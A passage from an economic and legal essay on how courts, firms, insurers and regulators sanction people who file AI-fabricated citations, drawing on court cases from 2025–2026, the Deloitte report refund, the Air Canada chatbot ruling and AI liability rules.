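The 90% figure is less damning than it sounds, because nearly all law firms are small. It is better compared with the share of lawyers who work in small practices. The American Bar Foundation estimated that in 2005 about three-quarters of American lawyers in private practice worked alone or in firms of up to 20. If that is still roughly true, small practices appear in Pfefferkorn's sample about three times as often per lawyer as larger ones. Some of this difference probably arises because many lawyers in large firms handle deals and never file a brief.

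Small practices may well make more of these errors. A solo lawyer often has no colleague to check citations and may not subscribe to a full legal database. It is less clear that they get caught more easily, because their opponents often have small budgets too and may not look up every case. A large firm in an expensive lawsuit faces opponents who can afford to check everything, but it may find it easier to resolve an embarrassing mistake before a judge writes about it.

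Courts could find out whether small practices make more citation errors or only get caught more often by running citation-checking software on a random sample of filings and having someone confirm the errors. If small practices do make more errors, free databases and cheaper checks would help them more than fines they can't pay. If they only get caught more often, larger firms are escaping penalties, and raising fines for everyone would do little about that.

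### Litigants without lawyers

Pfefferkorn's download also contained 160 American cases involving self-represented litigants, more than the 114 involving lawyers. These litigants have no law licence to lose and no firm behind them. Many represent themselves because they can't afford a lawyer, so a court may not be able to collect much from them.

Courts sometimes order large payments anyway. A concurring opinion in the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Prososki v. Regan* (2026) cites a Missouri appeal in which a self-represented litigant had to pay $10,000 in legal fees after citing 22 fictitious cases.

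Fines also do little to deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. Liu and colleagues note that self-represented litigants are often unaware that AI can fabricate cases, and they recommend guidance for them. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes an English taxpayer who cited nine nonexistent decisions to a tribunal. She said a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them, and she couldn't see what difference it made if they were fake. She had not known that real judgments were available free online.

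A court can still dismiss the case of a self-represented litigant who cannot pay a fine. How much this deters depends on what the case is worth. Dismissal is equivalent to a $20,000 fine for someone with a 40% chance of winning $50,000, but to a $500 fine for someone with a 1% chance. The threat therefore deters people with good claims most and people with hopeless ones least.

Striking out a case may nevertheless be the only effective penalty a court has left. In another English example from the *Ayinde* judgment, a former solicitor appealing against the loss of his licence cited 25 nonexistent cases. He never withdrew them, even though the regulator had pointed them out well before the hearing. The judge struck out his grounds of appeal.

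Courts can also require a litigant to get permission before filing again. This is useful against people who sue repeatedly, but it has little effect on someone with only one dispute. For most self-represented litigants, a better rule would require them to attach a copy of every case they cite. Finding the copies in a free database takes a few minutes, and an invented case has no copy to attach. A chatbot could write a fake copy, as one did in *Mata*, but filing it would be harder to excuse as ignorance.

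### Taking something other than money

Penalties other than fines can reach people who have no money, but each of them works poorly against some group.

| Penalty | What the user loses | Who else bears the cost | Works poorly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the case | The client and the fee | The client, who needs a new lawyer | Lawyers with plenty of other work |
| Bar from one court | Future cases there | Clients in that district | Lawyers based elsewhere |
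| Suspension | Months of income | All the lawyer's clients | People without a licence |
| Publicity | Reputation | Almost nobody | People whose clients won't hear of it |
| Compulsory training | A few hours | Almost nobody | People who already knew the risk |
| Striking a filing | The argument in it | The client | People who can easily file a new version |
| Dismissal | The case | The client | People with weak cases |
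| Filing restrictions | The freedom to sue again | The court, which must screen requests | People with only one dispute |
| Contempt | Money or liberty | The public, which funds the proceedings | People who were only careless |

Suspension is the heaviest of these penalties for most lawyers because they lose future income. If the lawyer with $20,000 in savings earns $10,000 a month, a six-month suspension costs $60,000, which is the break-even sanction in the running example. But its deterrent effect on other lawyers depends on how often regulators impose it. If they suspend one in ten of the lawyers courts catch, suspension adds only $6,000 to the average sanction.

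Suspension also does more harm to society than a fine does. A fine transfers money, while suspending a lawyer deprives clients of a service and the lawyer of income that nobody else receives. But regulators rarely have to suspend anyone if the threat deters carelessness.

Suspension can penalize a lawyer who already owes far more than any likely fine. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four AI-invented cases and had committed other ethical violations. She owed more than $647,000 in judgments, including a $7,500 sanction. Another $7,500 fine would probably have made no difference to her.

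### *Withers*: removal and a two-year bar

Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, mentioned earlier, barred two lawyers from her district in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026), a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and the city. She found that both sides had cited nonexistent cases. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used AI to research or write the briefs, and a local lawyer had put their name on them without reviewing the citations.

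Aycock removed all four from the case and referred them for discipline. She fined the two drafters $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from appearing in her district for two years. The two local lawyers paid $1,000 each. Her order lists "the financial resources of the responsible person" among the factors a court may consider, but doesn't discuss what any of the four could afford.

The two-year ban looks severe but may have hurt the drafters little. The city's lead lawyer practised mainly in Texas, Louisiana and Florida, and told Aycock that she had never worked on another Mississippi case. Being banned from a court she hardly used probably mattered less to her than the fee from this one case. The same ban would have hurt the local lawyers far more, but Aycock did not impose it on them because she found them only negligent.

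*Withers* also gives little reason to rely on training. The city's lead lawyer had attended several courses covering AI in 2025, and her firm already required verification of AI output, but she still filed four fake citations. Aycock ordered training only for the other drafter, who had not taken such a course. That lawyer had apologised at a hearing in January 2026, then filed AI-invented authorities in a bankruptcy case two months later, before Aycock had imposed any penalty. By then she plainly knew that AI invents cases, so a course seems unlikely to have been what she needed.

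### Nebraska: suspension within a month

The Nebraska Supreme Court decided *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal, on 20 March 2026. The husband's lawyer had filed a brief containing fictitious cases and invented quotations from real cases, statutes and court rules. The wife's lawyer pointed this out in August 2025. The husband's lawyer then denied using AI, blamed sloppy copying from Westlaw and a cracked laptop screen, and asked to file a corrected brief.

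The judges didn't believe that the lawyer had simply filed the wrong draft. They struck the brief, dismissed the husband's appeal and referred the lawyer to the state's disciplinary counsel. They did not need to decide whether he had used AI, because the duty to check applied either way.

By 9 April, an Omaha lawyer was facing suspension over 57 errors in 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026). The Nebraska Supreme Court suspended him on 16 April, after he admitted using AI, according to Jimenez's *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Lawyer Over AI Divorce Brief* (2026).

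The suspension came less than four weeks after the referral, unusually fast for professional discipline. Speed matters because a lawyer who keeps practising for a year or two after a referral can cover the penalty with income earned in the meantime, and because other lawyers are more likely to connect a quick penalty with the conduct that caused it. The denials make the case less useful as a guide to the penalty for carelessness alone, since the court also faulted the lawyer's candour.

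### When the client pays for the lawyer's lapse

The husband in *Prososki* lost his appeal over a brief he had not written. The judges reduced the unfairness by reviewing the trial court's decision for plain error, an obvious mistake that would be unjust to leave uncorrected. They found none. The review protected him from the worst outcome, but he never got the ordinary appeal a competent lawyer would have given him. The judges also left his wife free to ask for her legal fees. Jimenez (2026) says in *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Attorney for AI Hallucinations in Divorce Brief* that the husband faces $52,000 in such fees, though the March opinion awarded none.

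Other courts also dispose of cases over fabricated citations. *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (Buckley, 2026) reports that the court also struck a response in a separate case. These were its first rulings on AI fabrications.

Dismissing a client's claim is a wasteful way to punish the lawyer. Suppose the claim is worth $90,000 on average and the lawyer will receive a third of any winnings. Dismissal costs the lawyer $30,000 and the client $60,000. A $30,000 fine would cost the lawyer the same and leave the client's claim intact. If the lawyer can't pay a fine, dismissal still takes away the expected fee, but two-thirds of the loss falls on the client, who could not realistically have checked the brief.

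A lawyer who can't pay a large fine can't pay a large malpractice judgment either, so the usual answer, that the client can sue for malpractice, works only if an insurer pays. Removing the lawyer harms the client less, but it still causes some hardship. In *Withers*, Aycock cancelled the trial and gave both sides 60 days to find new lawyers. If the plaintiff neither found one nor chose to represent himself, she would dismiss his case. She acknowledged the hardship but thought the seriousness of the misconduct outweighed it.

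A court can usually spare the client by striking the brief, letting a new lawyer file another and making the first lawyer pay for the delay. Dismissal makes more sense when the client took part, as the judge found in *Couvrette*, or when litigants invent the cases themselves.

### Referral and contempt in England

*Ayinde* shows how English judges choose between these penalties. In the first of two cases that the High Court heard together, a trainee barrister working with a charity, the Haringey Law Centre, cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. When the council's lawyer asked about them, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the charity sent it. A judge at an earlier hearing had ordered the barrister and the charity to pay the council £2,000 each and referred them to their regulators.

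In the second case, a client claiming £89.4 million did his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking it. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

The High Court of Justice listed penalties ranging from public criticism and costs orders to contempt and referral to the police. It said criticism alone would rarely be enough, and that a referral to the regulator would usually be appropriate.

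Contempt can bring up to two years in prison, so it is a serious threat even to someone with no money. But it doesn't cover negligence. The court must be sure that the person knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. Contempt did not apply to the solicitor in the second case because the judges accepted that he had not realised the cases were fake, since someone trying to deceive a judge would be unlikely to invent a decision by that same judge.

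The barrister denied using AI for her research. The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or lied about using AI, and that either could be contempt. They still decided not to start proceedings, partly because some facts were hard to settle in a summary hearing. She was also very junior, worked in difficult conditions and already faced a regulator's investigation, and there were questions about how others had trained and supervised her. The judges added that their leniency was not a precedent.

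Contempt thus mainly penalizes lying about a lapse. It gives a lawyer with no savings a reason to admit an error, but little reason to check a draft that the lawyer believes is sound.

The £2,000 orders show another limit on fines. The charity had little public funding and a very large caseload. A penalty large enough to deter a commercial firm might have closed it, and much of the harm would have fallen on its homeless clients. The judges referred its chief executive to his regulator because he had responded inadequately to the council's warnings. A referral puts pressure on the person in charge without taking money from the service.

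### Collecting the money

Some people can pay but don't. Law360 reports that the $39,000 New York order mentioned earlier came in October 2026, after the lawyers who were owed the money had tried to collect it directly from the man who owed it.

If courts collect only half of what they impose, the break-even sanction in the running example doubles from $60,000 to $120,000. Collecting the money also takes time, which reduces what opponents gain from exposing fake citations.

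A lawyer's licence makes a fine easier to collect, because a court can refuse to hear a lawyer who hasn't paid and a regulator can make payment a condition of returning to practice. A lawyer with $20,000 in savings who earns $120,000 a year has good reason to pay a $60,000 fine over several years, because losing the right to practise would cost more. Suspending the same lawyer immediately makes the fine harder to collect, so a court considering both penalties may do better to allow instalments and suspend the lawyer only if payments stop.

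Courts have less power over self-represented litigants, although they can refuse new filings until the person pays. In an ordinary American personal bankruptcy, a fine owed to a court generally survives, but a debt to an opponent for legal fees may be wiped out unless the harm was wilful. The opponent who found the fake cases is therefore more likely than the court to go unpaid.

### What insurance adds and what it weakens

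An insurer can provide the money that a lawyer lacks, but it may not make the lawyer careful. Shavell showed that people who must buy full cover take proper care if the insurer can observe their precautions and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, they take no care, because the insurer pays for any harm and the premium stays the same however careful they are.

Suppose an insurer covers a $200,000 penalty and expects to pay $2,000 for each unchecked brief and nothing for a properly checked one. If it can see which briefs the lawyer checked and charge accordingly, a $600 check saves the lawyer $2,000 in premiums, so the lawyer does it even with only $20,000 in savings. If it can't, checking doesn't lower the premium, and a fully covered lawyer has no financial reason to do even the $50 lookup. Without insurance, the same lawyer would at least have done the lookup to avoid an average loss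 of $200.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the insured person pays, partly solves this problem. With a $20,000 deductible, skipping the check still costs the lawyer $200 on average, the same as with no insurance, and the insurer pays the remaining $180,000. To get the lawyer to do the full check, the insurer would need to offer a discount of just over $400 for each brief the lawyer could prove they had checked. The log of opened cases described earlier could help provide that proof, though an insurer would find it harder to tell whether anyone had read the cases.

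Lawyers with few assets have little reason to buy malpractice insurance. If a lawyer with $20,000 bought a $200,000 policy without a deductible, 90% of the premium would go toward losses the lawyer would never have to pay. This is why Shavell considered making insurance compulsory. Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, but Oregon and Idaho do.

An alternative is to require people to own a minimum amount before they can take part in a risky activity. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that this can exclude people who ought to take part. A rule that lawyers must hold $60,000 in reserve would exclude some new solo practitioners who check everything, and whose clients may be unable to afford anyone else. The same rule for self-represented litigants would keep poor people out of court.

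Existing malpractice insurance only partly solves this problem. It mainly covers claims by clients, and American policies typically exclude fines, penalties and sanctions. Whether a fee award counts as an excluded sanction depends on the policy's wording and on state law. The exclusion makes lawyers pay their own fines, which preserves their incentive to check the AI's work, but an opponent owed an excluded award goes unpaid when the lawyer has no money. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether, apparently because officials feared that it would weaken deterrence.

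Malpractice insurers also want fewer lapses, because a client whose case fails over fake citations may make a claim. *Courts Are Losing Patience with AI Hallucinations*, a post by Graebe on the blog of the North Carolina malpractice insurer Lawyers Mutual, described the penalties in *Couvrette* and warned readers to verify authorities before filing. Such advice costs insurers little and may reach solo practitioners who have no firm to train them, but a discount on premiums for lawyers who prove they check their citations would give them a stronger reason to follow it.

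Insurers can also refuse the risk. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, intended for several types of liability policy, including professional cover. It isn't clear how many malpractice insurers have adopted similar wording. If such exclusions became standard, lawyers would have more reason to check AI output or avoid using AI, but a client whose case was dismissed over fabricated citations might be left with a claim against a lawyer who has only $20,000.

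## Making firms answer for unchecked AI work

A lawyer with $20,000 in savings can't pay a $200,000 penalty, but the firm that employs the lawyer often can. The firm also controls much of what makes checking easy or hard. It sets internal deadlines, buys the research tools, and decides how many people work on a case and whether they can bill for time spent checking citations. An associate with one evening to finish a brief may skip the check even if the personal penalty is heavy, while a partner can assign a second person to help.

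A firm can check how its lawyers prepare a brief, while a judge usually learns this only after something has gone wrong. A partner can ask for printouts of the cases or look at the research database's log. Suppose looking up the citations in a draft costs $50, and a partner does this for one draft in four, at an average cost of $12.50 per brief. If one draft in five contains a fake case, an associate who would lose a $1,000 bonus over it has reason to do the lookup first. A court that catches one bad brief in twenty would need a $5,000 fine to create the same incentive.

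A solo practitioner has no such supervisor. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reports that one lawyer in *Withers*, who worked alone, had used an AI drafting program in various cases for six months without checking any of its output.

### When a firm is better off not looking

The simplest way to hold a firm responsible is to make it strictly liable for every lapse that is discovered, however careful it was. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, see advantages in this. The firm has to count the full cost of its employees' wrongs when it decides how much work to take on, and it can choose its own precautions, which it understands better than a judge does.

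The drawback is that a firm that polices its staff may uncover wrongs the authorities would have missed, and then has to pay for them. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees break the rules if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of 20%. If the firm monitors, only three do, but the probability rises to 50%. The table adds the running example's harm of $10,000 per wrong.

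| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrongs | 5 | 3 |
| Harm to others | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Probability of detection | 20% | 50% |
| Expected penalties, fixed fine of $20,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected penalties, fixed fine of $50,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Expected penalties, $50,000 fine reduced to $20,000 for firms that monitor and report | $50,000 | $30,000 |

Monitoring prevents $20,000 of harm, but under any fixed fine it raises the firm's expected penalties by 50%, so a heavier fine only gives the firm a stronger reason not to monitor.

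Arlen and Kraakman propose a high default penalty and a lower one for firms that monitor, investigate and report properly. Each penalty is the harm divided by the probability of detection in that case, which here gives $50,000 and $20,000. Monitoring then saves the firm $20,000 in expected penalties, which equals the harm it prevents, so the firm monitors whenever monitoring costs less than $20,000. The lower penalty stays above zero because the three remaining wrongs still harm people.

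The gap between the penalties sometimes has to be wider. If employees can't tell whether anyone is monitoring them, a firm could deter them by announcing a programme it never runs. It would then expect to pay $30,000 in penalties, for three wrongs at a 20% chance of detection, the same as a firm that really monitors. If monitoring costs $10,000, the default penalty must exceed about $66,700 to make pretending more expensive than monitoring. The penalties must also give a firm that has already found a wrong a reason to report it. If the authorities have a 20% chance of finding that wrong unaided, the default penalty must exceed $100,000 so that the firm expects to pay more by staying silent than the certain $20,000 for reporting.

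Courts can run such a system only if they can tell good monitoring from bad. Coffee (2022) doubts that this happens in the American system. He writes that companies get very generous sentencing credits for compliance plans that have failed, rarely report their own misconduct, and can absorb the penalties as a cost of doing business.

For AI work, the timing of a check decides how serious the problem is. A firm that finds a fake case before filing deletes it and has broken no rule, so strict liability gives it every reason to look. It has much less reason to look at briefs it has already filed. A firm that catches one lawyer filing unchecked AI research may prefer not to open that lawyer's last forty briefs, and those are the ones a court would most like someone to open. Lower penalties therefore make most sense for firms that audit past work and report what they find. (Arlen and Kraakman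 wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, but they think the same structure suits accidental wrongs under strict liability.)

### *Lacey*: the firms pay

*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, shows how an error can pass from one law firm to another. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer at Ellis George used AI to produce an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues on the case at K&L Gates, who put its research into the brief. They didn't know AI had produced the outline and didn't ask, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. According to LawNext's *AI Hallucinations Strike Again* (2025), the tools included CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, both made for lawyers, as well as Google Gemini.

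About nine of the 27 citations in the first brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge acting as special master, couldn't find two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers. They sent a new version the same day without those two citations but with about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner wrote that the first brief had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him and that he had almost put the invented material into an order.

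He struck the briefs, denied the plaintiff the evidence she sought, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalize any individual lawyer, calling the episode a "collective debacle" and accepting their apologies. Each firm was liable for the whole sum, so the other side could collect it from either firm and leave the two to divide it between themselves.

This fits the way the error happened. Each group of lawyers could plausibly have thought the other had done the checking, and a fine on one person would not have changed that arrangement. The amount is harder to defend. State Farm's lawyers put their costs at nearly $25,000, but Wilner awarded only $5,000 of that because he thought deterrence didn't require full compensation. He expected the loss of the motion to be the main deterrent. But the client, whom he described as clearly not at fault, bore that loss, and $31,100 is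 a very small sum for a firm the size of K&L Gates.

### *Johnson v. Dunn*: the lawyers go and their firm is released

Two months later, a federal judge in Alabama did the reverse in a case involving Butler Snow, a large firm defending the state's former prisons commissioner against a prisoner's claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, *Sanctions Order*, 2025). William Cranford drafted two motions, and Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up. Cranford tidied the grammar, then signed and filed the motions. He didn't normally check citations that came from his supervisors. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, skimmed one motion and did not review the other. The prisoner's lawyers found five false citations.

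Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to give a copy of her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm.

Manasco rejected fines. She reviewed earlier AI cases, most with fines between $500 and $5,000, and wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She also considered fines too light for the misconduct and thought they would have little effect when the client knows what happened and keeps the lawyer anyway. Alabama's attorney general knew what had happened and told her through a representative that Lunsford was still his "counsel of choice". EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* calls the decision an escalation and argues for sanctions in proportion to the error.

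Butler Snow itself received no sanction, although it had told Manasco that it would accept a modest one. Rule 11, which normally makes a firm share the blame, didn't apply because both filings were discovery motions. Manasco therefore had to rely on the court's inherent power, which required bad faith or something close to it. She found neither in a firm that had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission and full checks when they used it for research. The firm might well have had to pay if the same five citations had appeared in an ordinary brief, so the case is weak authority for treating a policy as a defence.

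The firm still paid heavily to check its past work. It reviewed the group's filings in Alabama's federal courts and the regional appeals court since April 2023, then hired a second firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the review. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. At the running example's $600 per filing, that would cost $198,000, and the real bill was probably higher. Manasco cited the results as a reason not to suspend the three lawyers from her district. Arlen and Kraakman recommend roughly this approach, with lighter penalties for firms that investigate themselves, though this firm began its review after the court had discovered the fabrications.

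Butler Snow's earlier precautions were weaker. Practice group leaders could use AI without asking anyone, and the firm had no rule about whose names went on a filing. Lunsford told the judge that his group did not expect a junior lawyer to check a senior lawyer's citations. The firm promised to review every citation before filing, but only after the motions had gone wrong. Under Arlen and Kraakman's scheme, Butler Snow probably wouldn't have qualified for the lower penalty, which even a firm with flawless precautions would have had to pay.

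### Repeated lapses at large firms

Gordon Rees, another very large American firm, has faced more than one accusation of AI misuse. In October 2025, it admitted that one of its lawyers had lied to an Alabama bankruptcy court by denying she had used AI. Bloomberg Law's *Gordon Rees Admits AI Misuse in Hospital Bankruptcy, Repays Fees* (2025) reports that the firm repaid more than $55,000 to the law firms representing the bankrupt hospital and its lender. The judge later reprimanded the lawyer, who had left the firm. He called her use of AI "particularly egregious" because the other parties and the court had repeatedly pointed out the flaws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*.

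The *AI Hallucinations Court Complete Guide*, from the anonymous blog The Criterion AI, says that a court reprimanded the firm itself, Gordon Rees, in December 2025 over a second case. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes a third accusation, from February 2026. An opponent alleged that Gordon Rees had cited a real California decision for the opposite of what it held, though this was not a court's finding. If the allegation is right, a quick lookup would have confirmed that the case exists but would not have revealed the error.

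Three accusations don't prove that Gordon Rees is more careless than other firms. Suppose one brief in 500 contains a fake case and courts catch 5% of those. A firm that files 10,000 briefs a year would be caught about once a year, while an equally careless solo lawyer who files 50 would be caught about once in 200 years. The better reason to punish a large firm more heavily for a second lapse is that its management knew about the first and could have changed how everyone works.

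Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, had the money and staff to check its work, which a solo lawyer might lack. But in April 2026, it apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a filing that contained material invented by AI, which the opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner had spotted. The firm said it had AI training and a policy that required checking, but its lawyers hadn't followed the policy and a second review had also missed the errors.

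### Should a written policy be a defence?

Butler Snow and Sullivan & Cromwell both had policies that would have prevented their errors if anyone had followed them. A firm can issue a policy in a single email, so if having one cleared the firm, every firm would write one, and only the employee who broke it would be penalized. The firm would keep profiting from fast work, and its managers would have little reason to find out whether employees had time to follow the policy.

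A firm does not need a reduced penalty as an incentive to check briefs before filing, because avoiding the penalty is reason enough. A reduction is useful for encouraging steps that expose the firm to new penalties, mainly auditing old filings and reporting the results. A sensible rule would therefore give no reduction for having a policy of checking briefs and a substantial reduction for a real audit.

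To show that its policy worked, a firm could produce records that exist only if people followed it, such as logs of opened cases and a list of drafts that reviewers sent back. If one AI draft in five contains an error, a firm that claims to have reviewed a hundred drafts and sent none back almost certainly didn't check them properly.

Some judges have begun to issue orders about how a firm works. In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine told a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent further errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania judge ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group as a lesson to others. Such orders address the cause more directly than a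 fine does. But a new procedure can go unused, as Butler Snow's old one did, unless the judge later asks whether anyone follows it.

### Self-assessment in New South Wales

The best evidence that regulating a firm's management can help comes from Australia and predates chatbots. In 2001, New South Wales began to let law firms incorporate. An incorporated firm had to make one of its lawyer-directors responsible for having "appropriate management systems", and the regulator asked the firm to rate itself against ten objectives, including competent work and proper supervision. Christine Parker, Tahlia Gordon and Steve Mark reported in 2010 that complaints per lawyer fell by about two-thirds after firms completed their first self-assessment.

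A fall that large deserves attention, but the study can't show that self-assessment caused all of it, because firms weren't randomly assigned to the scheme. Some may have assessed themselves after an unusually bad period and would have improved anyway. Mark also ran the scheme as commissioner.

The study found little sign that firms that rated their own systems highly did better than firms that rated theirs lower. Answering the questions may have helped firms more than the systems did, or the ratings may have meant little. Either way, a court shouldn't put much weight on a firm's own description of its AI controls.

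The complaints also didn't measure fabricated citations, since clients complain about delay, bills and lawyers who don't return calls, and rarely know whether a case in their brief exists. The study therefore supports asking every firm specific questions, such as who opens the cited cases and where they record it, but a regulator would have to sample filings to learn whether asking them reduced AI errors.

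### A refund and a chatbot's promise

Outside litigation, the penalty often comes from a contract. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the government published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, just under A$98,000, and issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model. The firm maintained that the errors did not affect its findings.

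The refund was about 22% of the fee. The consultant paid it only because the report was public and an expert happened to read it closely. A confidential report to a company's board might never get that scrutiny. If one flawed report in twenty comes to light, a refund of this size costs the consultant an average of about A$4,900 per flawed report, not counting damage to its reputation.

A contract could let the customer withhold the last payment until someone has looked up every reference. The check might take an official a day and would almost certainly expose any invented sources, so the penalty wouldn't need to be many times the harm. Few court sanctions can work this way, because the person who relies on a brief isn't the one paying for it.

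In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim the airline's bereavement discount later. Another page of the site said he couldn't, but no employee could have checked the chatbot's answer. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another.

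For a company with a chatbot, verification mostly means testing the system before customers use it and sampling its answers afterwards. The award was much too small to justify that expense by itself. It covered one customer's loss, and most people who lose a few hundred dollars never bring a claim. If one misled customer in fifty brings a claim, the company pays an average of C$13 for each C$650 loss. A regulator or a class action, which combines many small claims, could bring the penalty closer to the harm.

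### What the EU requires of deployers

Under the European Union's AI Act, authorities can fine a company for poor oversight even if no one has proved harm. The Act places duties on deployers, organisations that use AI systems in their professional work. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Deployers of these systems must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor how the systems perform, and keep their logs for at least six months. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies.

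These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The fines don't depend on catching a particular error, which matters more than their size. An inspector can ask for the logs and the overseers' training records at any time. Arlen and Kraakman suggest separate inspections of this kind for firms that might be unable to pay after harm has occurred.

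Most of the lapses described so far would fall outside the high-risk rules. Those rules cover AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not AI that lawyers use to draft briefs or consultants use to write reports. Another provision is more relevant to the Deloitte case. Since 2 August 2026, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This gives companies that would rather not mention AI a reason to review the text, though they may be tempted to review it just enough to qualify for the exemption.

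### Should the developer share the bill?

The AI's developer can also prevent errors by building a more accurate tool. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) ask how a legislator should divide liability between the user and the developer when users overestimate the tool's accuracy.

In their model, an AI predicts whether conditions favour a risky decision. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to give an intensive treatment after an AI has read a scan. If conditions are unfavourable, the risky decision does harm H to someone else. If they are favourable, it brings a benefit with probability v and otherwise nothing. The user chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is the probability of learning whether there is any benefit. The user then takes the risky decision if the AI's prediction is favourable, unless they have learned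 that there is no benefit.

Let q again be the chance that the AI is wrong. After a favourable prediction, the expected harm is

q · [1 − (1 − v) · e] · H

Each unit of effort reduces it by q · (1 − v) · H. Now let the user bear a share α of the liability and believe that the error rate is q̂, which is lower than q. To this user, a unit of effort seems to save only

α · q̂ · (1 − v) · H

Suppose H is $10,000, v is one half, and the AI is wrong 10% of the time. A unit of effort then prevents $500 of harm. A fully liable user who thinks the error rate is 2% acts as if it prevented only $100. If the developer bears half the liability, that falls to $50. Sharing liability therefore further reduces the user's effort, which was already too low.

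The case for splitting liability between users and developers depends on the developer's incentives. Obidzinski and Oytana assume a single seller that chooses how accurate to make the AI and charges as much as the user will pay. In their model, users should bear all the liability if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly. A more accurate tool saves them money in court, so they pay more for it, and the developer earns the full value of each improvement without being sued.

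This fails when users misjudge the tool. Suppose, as an extreme case that leaves user effort aside, that users believe the error rate is 1% whatever the developer does. The developer could cut the true rate from 10% to 5% at a cost of $200 per use, preventing $500 of harm, but users won't pay for the improvement because they don't think it changes anything. If users bear all the liability, the developer leaves the tool as it is. If the developer bears more than 40%, the improvement saves it over $200 and becomes worth making. A share far above 40% would not make the tool more accurate here and would reduce users' effort further.

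Users might overestimate improvements in the tool's accuracy, which would lead the developer to make it more accurate than is worth the expense. Giving the developer some liability corrects this, and users may respond to the less accurate tool by putting in more effort. If users notice improvements but underestimate them, the effect of sharing liability is uncertain, because a better tool also leads users to take less care, which adds to the developer's liability.

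The model therefore gives no fixed percentage of liability for users. Those who judge the tool correctly should bear full liability, while those who overrate it should sometimes bear less, depending on how large their mistake is and how it changes as the tool improves. Obidzinski and Oytana concede that a legislator will often lack this information. They leave out attempts to correct users' beliefs, though they note that a monopolist has no reason to educate its customers.

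A developer can also try to avoid its share of liability by contract. A user who thinks the error rate is 1% would accept all the liability for a $10,000 harm in return for a discount of just over $100. If the error rate is actually 10%, the user's expected cost is $1,000. The law would have to prevent developers from using their terms of service to shift their share to users.

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to include software, but the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as those from a failed lawsuit. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025.

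The argument for making developers pay for fabricated citations is fairly weak when the user is a law firm. Most lawyers now have good reason to know that AI invents cases, the lookup costs $50, and the firm can usually pay. The argument is stronger when the user is a self-represented litigant, who may trust the tool completely and have no assets a court could seize. Obidzinski and Oytana cite a relevant 2005 result by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, which is that the manufacturer may have to cover part of the harm when the consumer can't pay for it.

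## Whether sanctions have changed lawyers' behaviour

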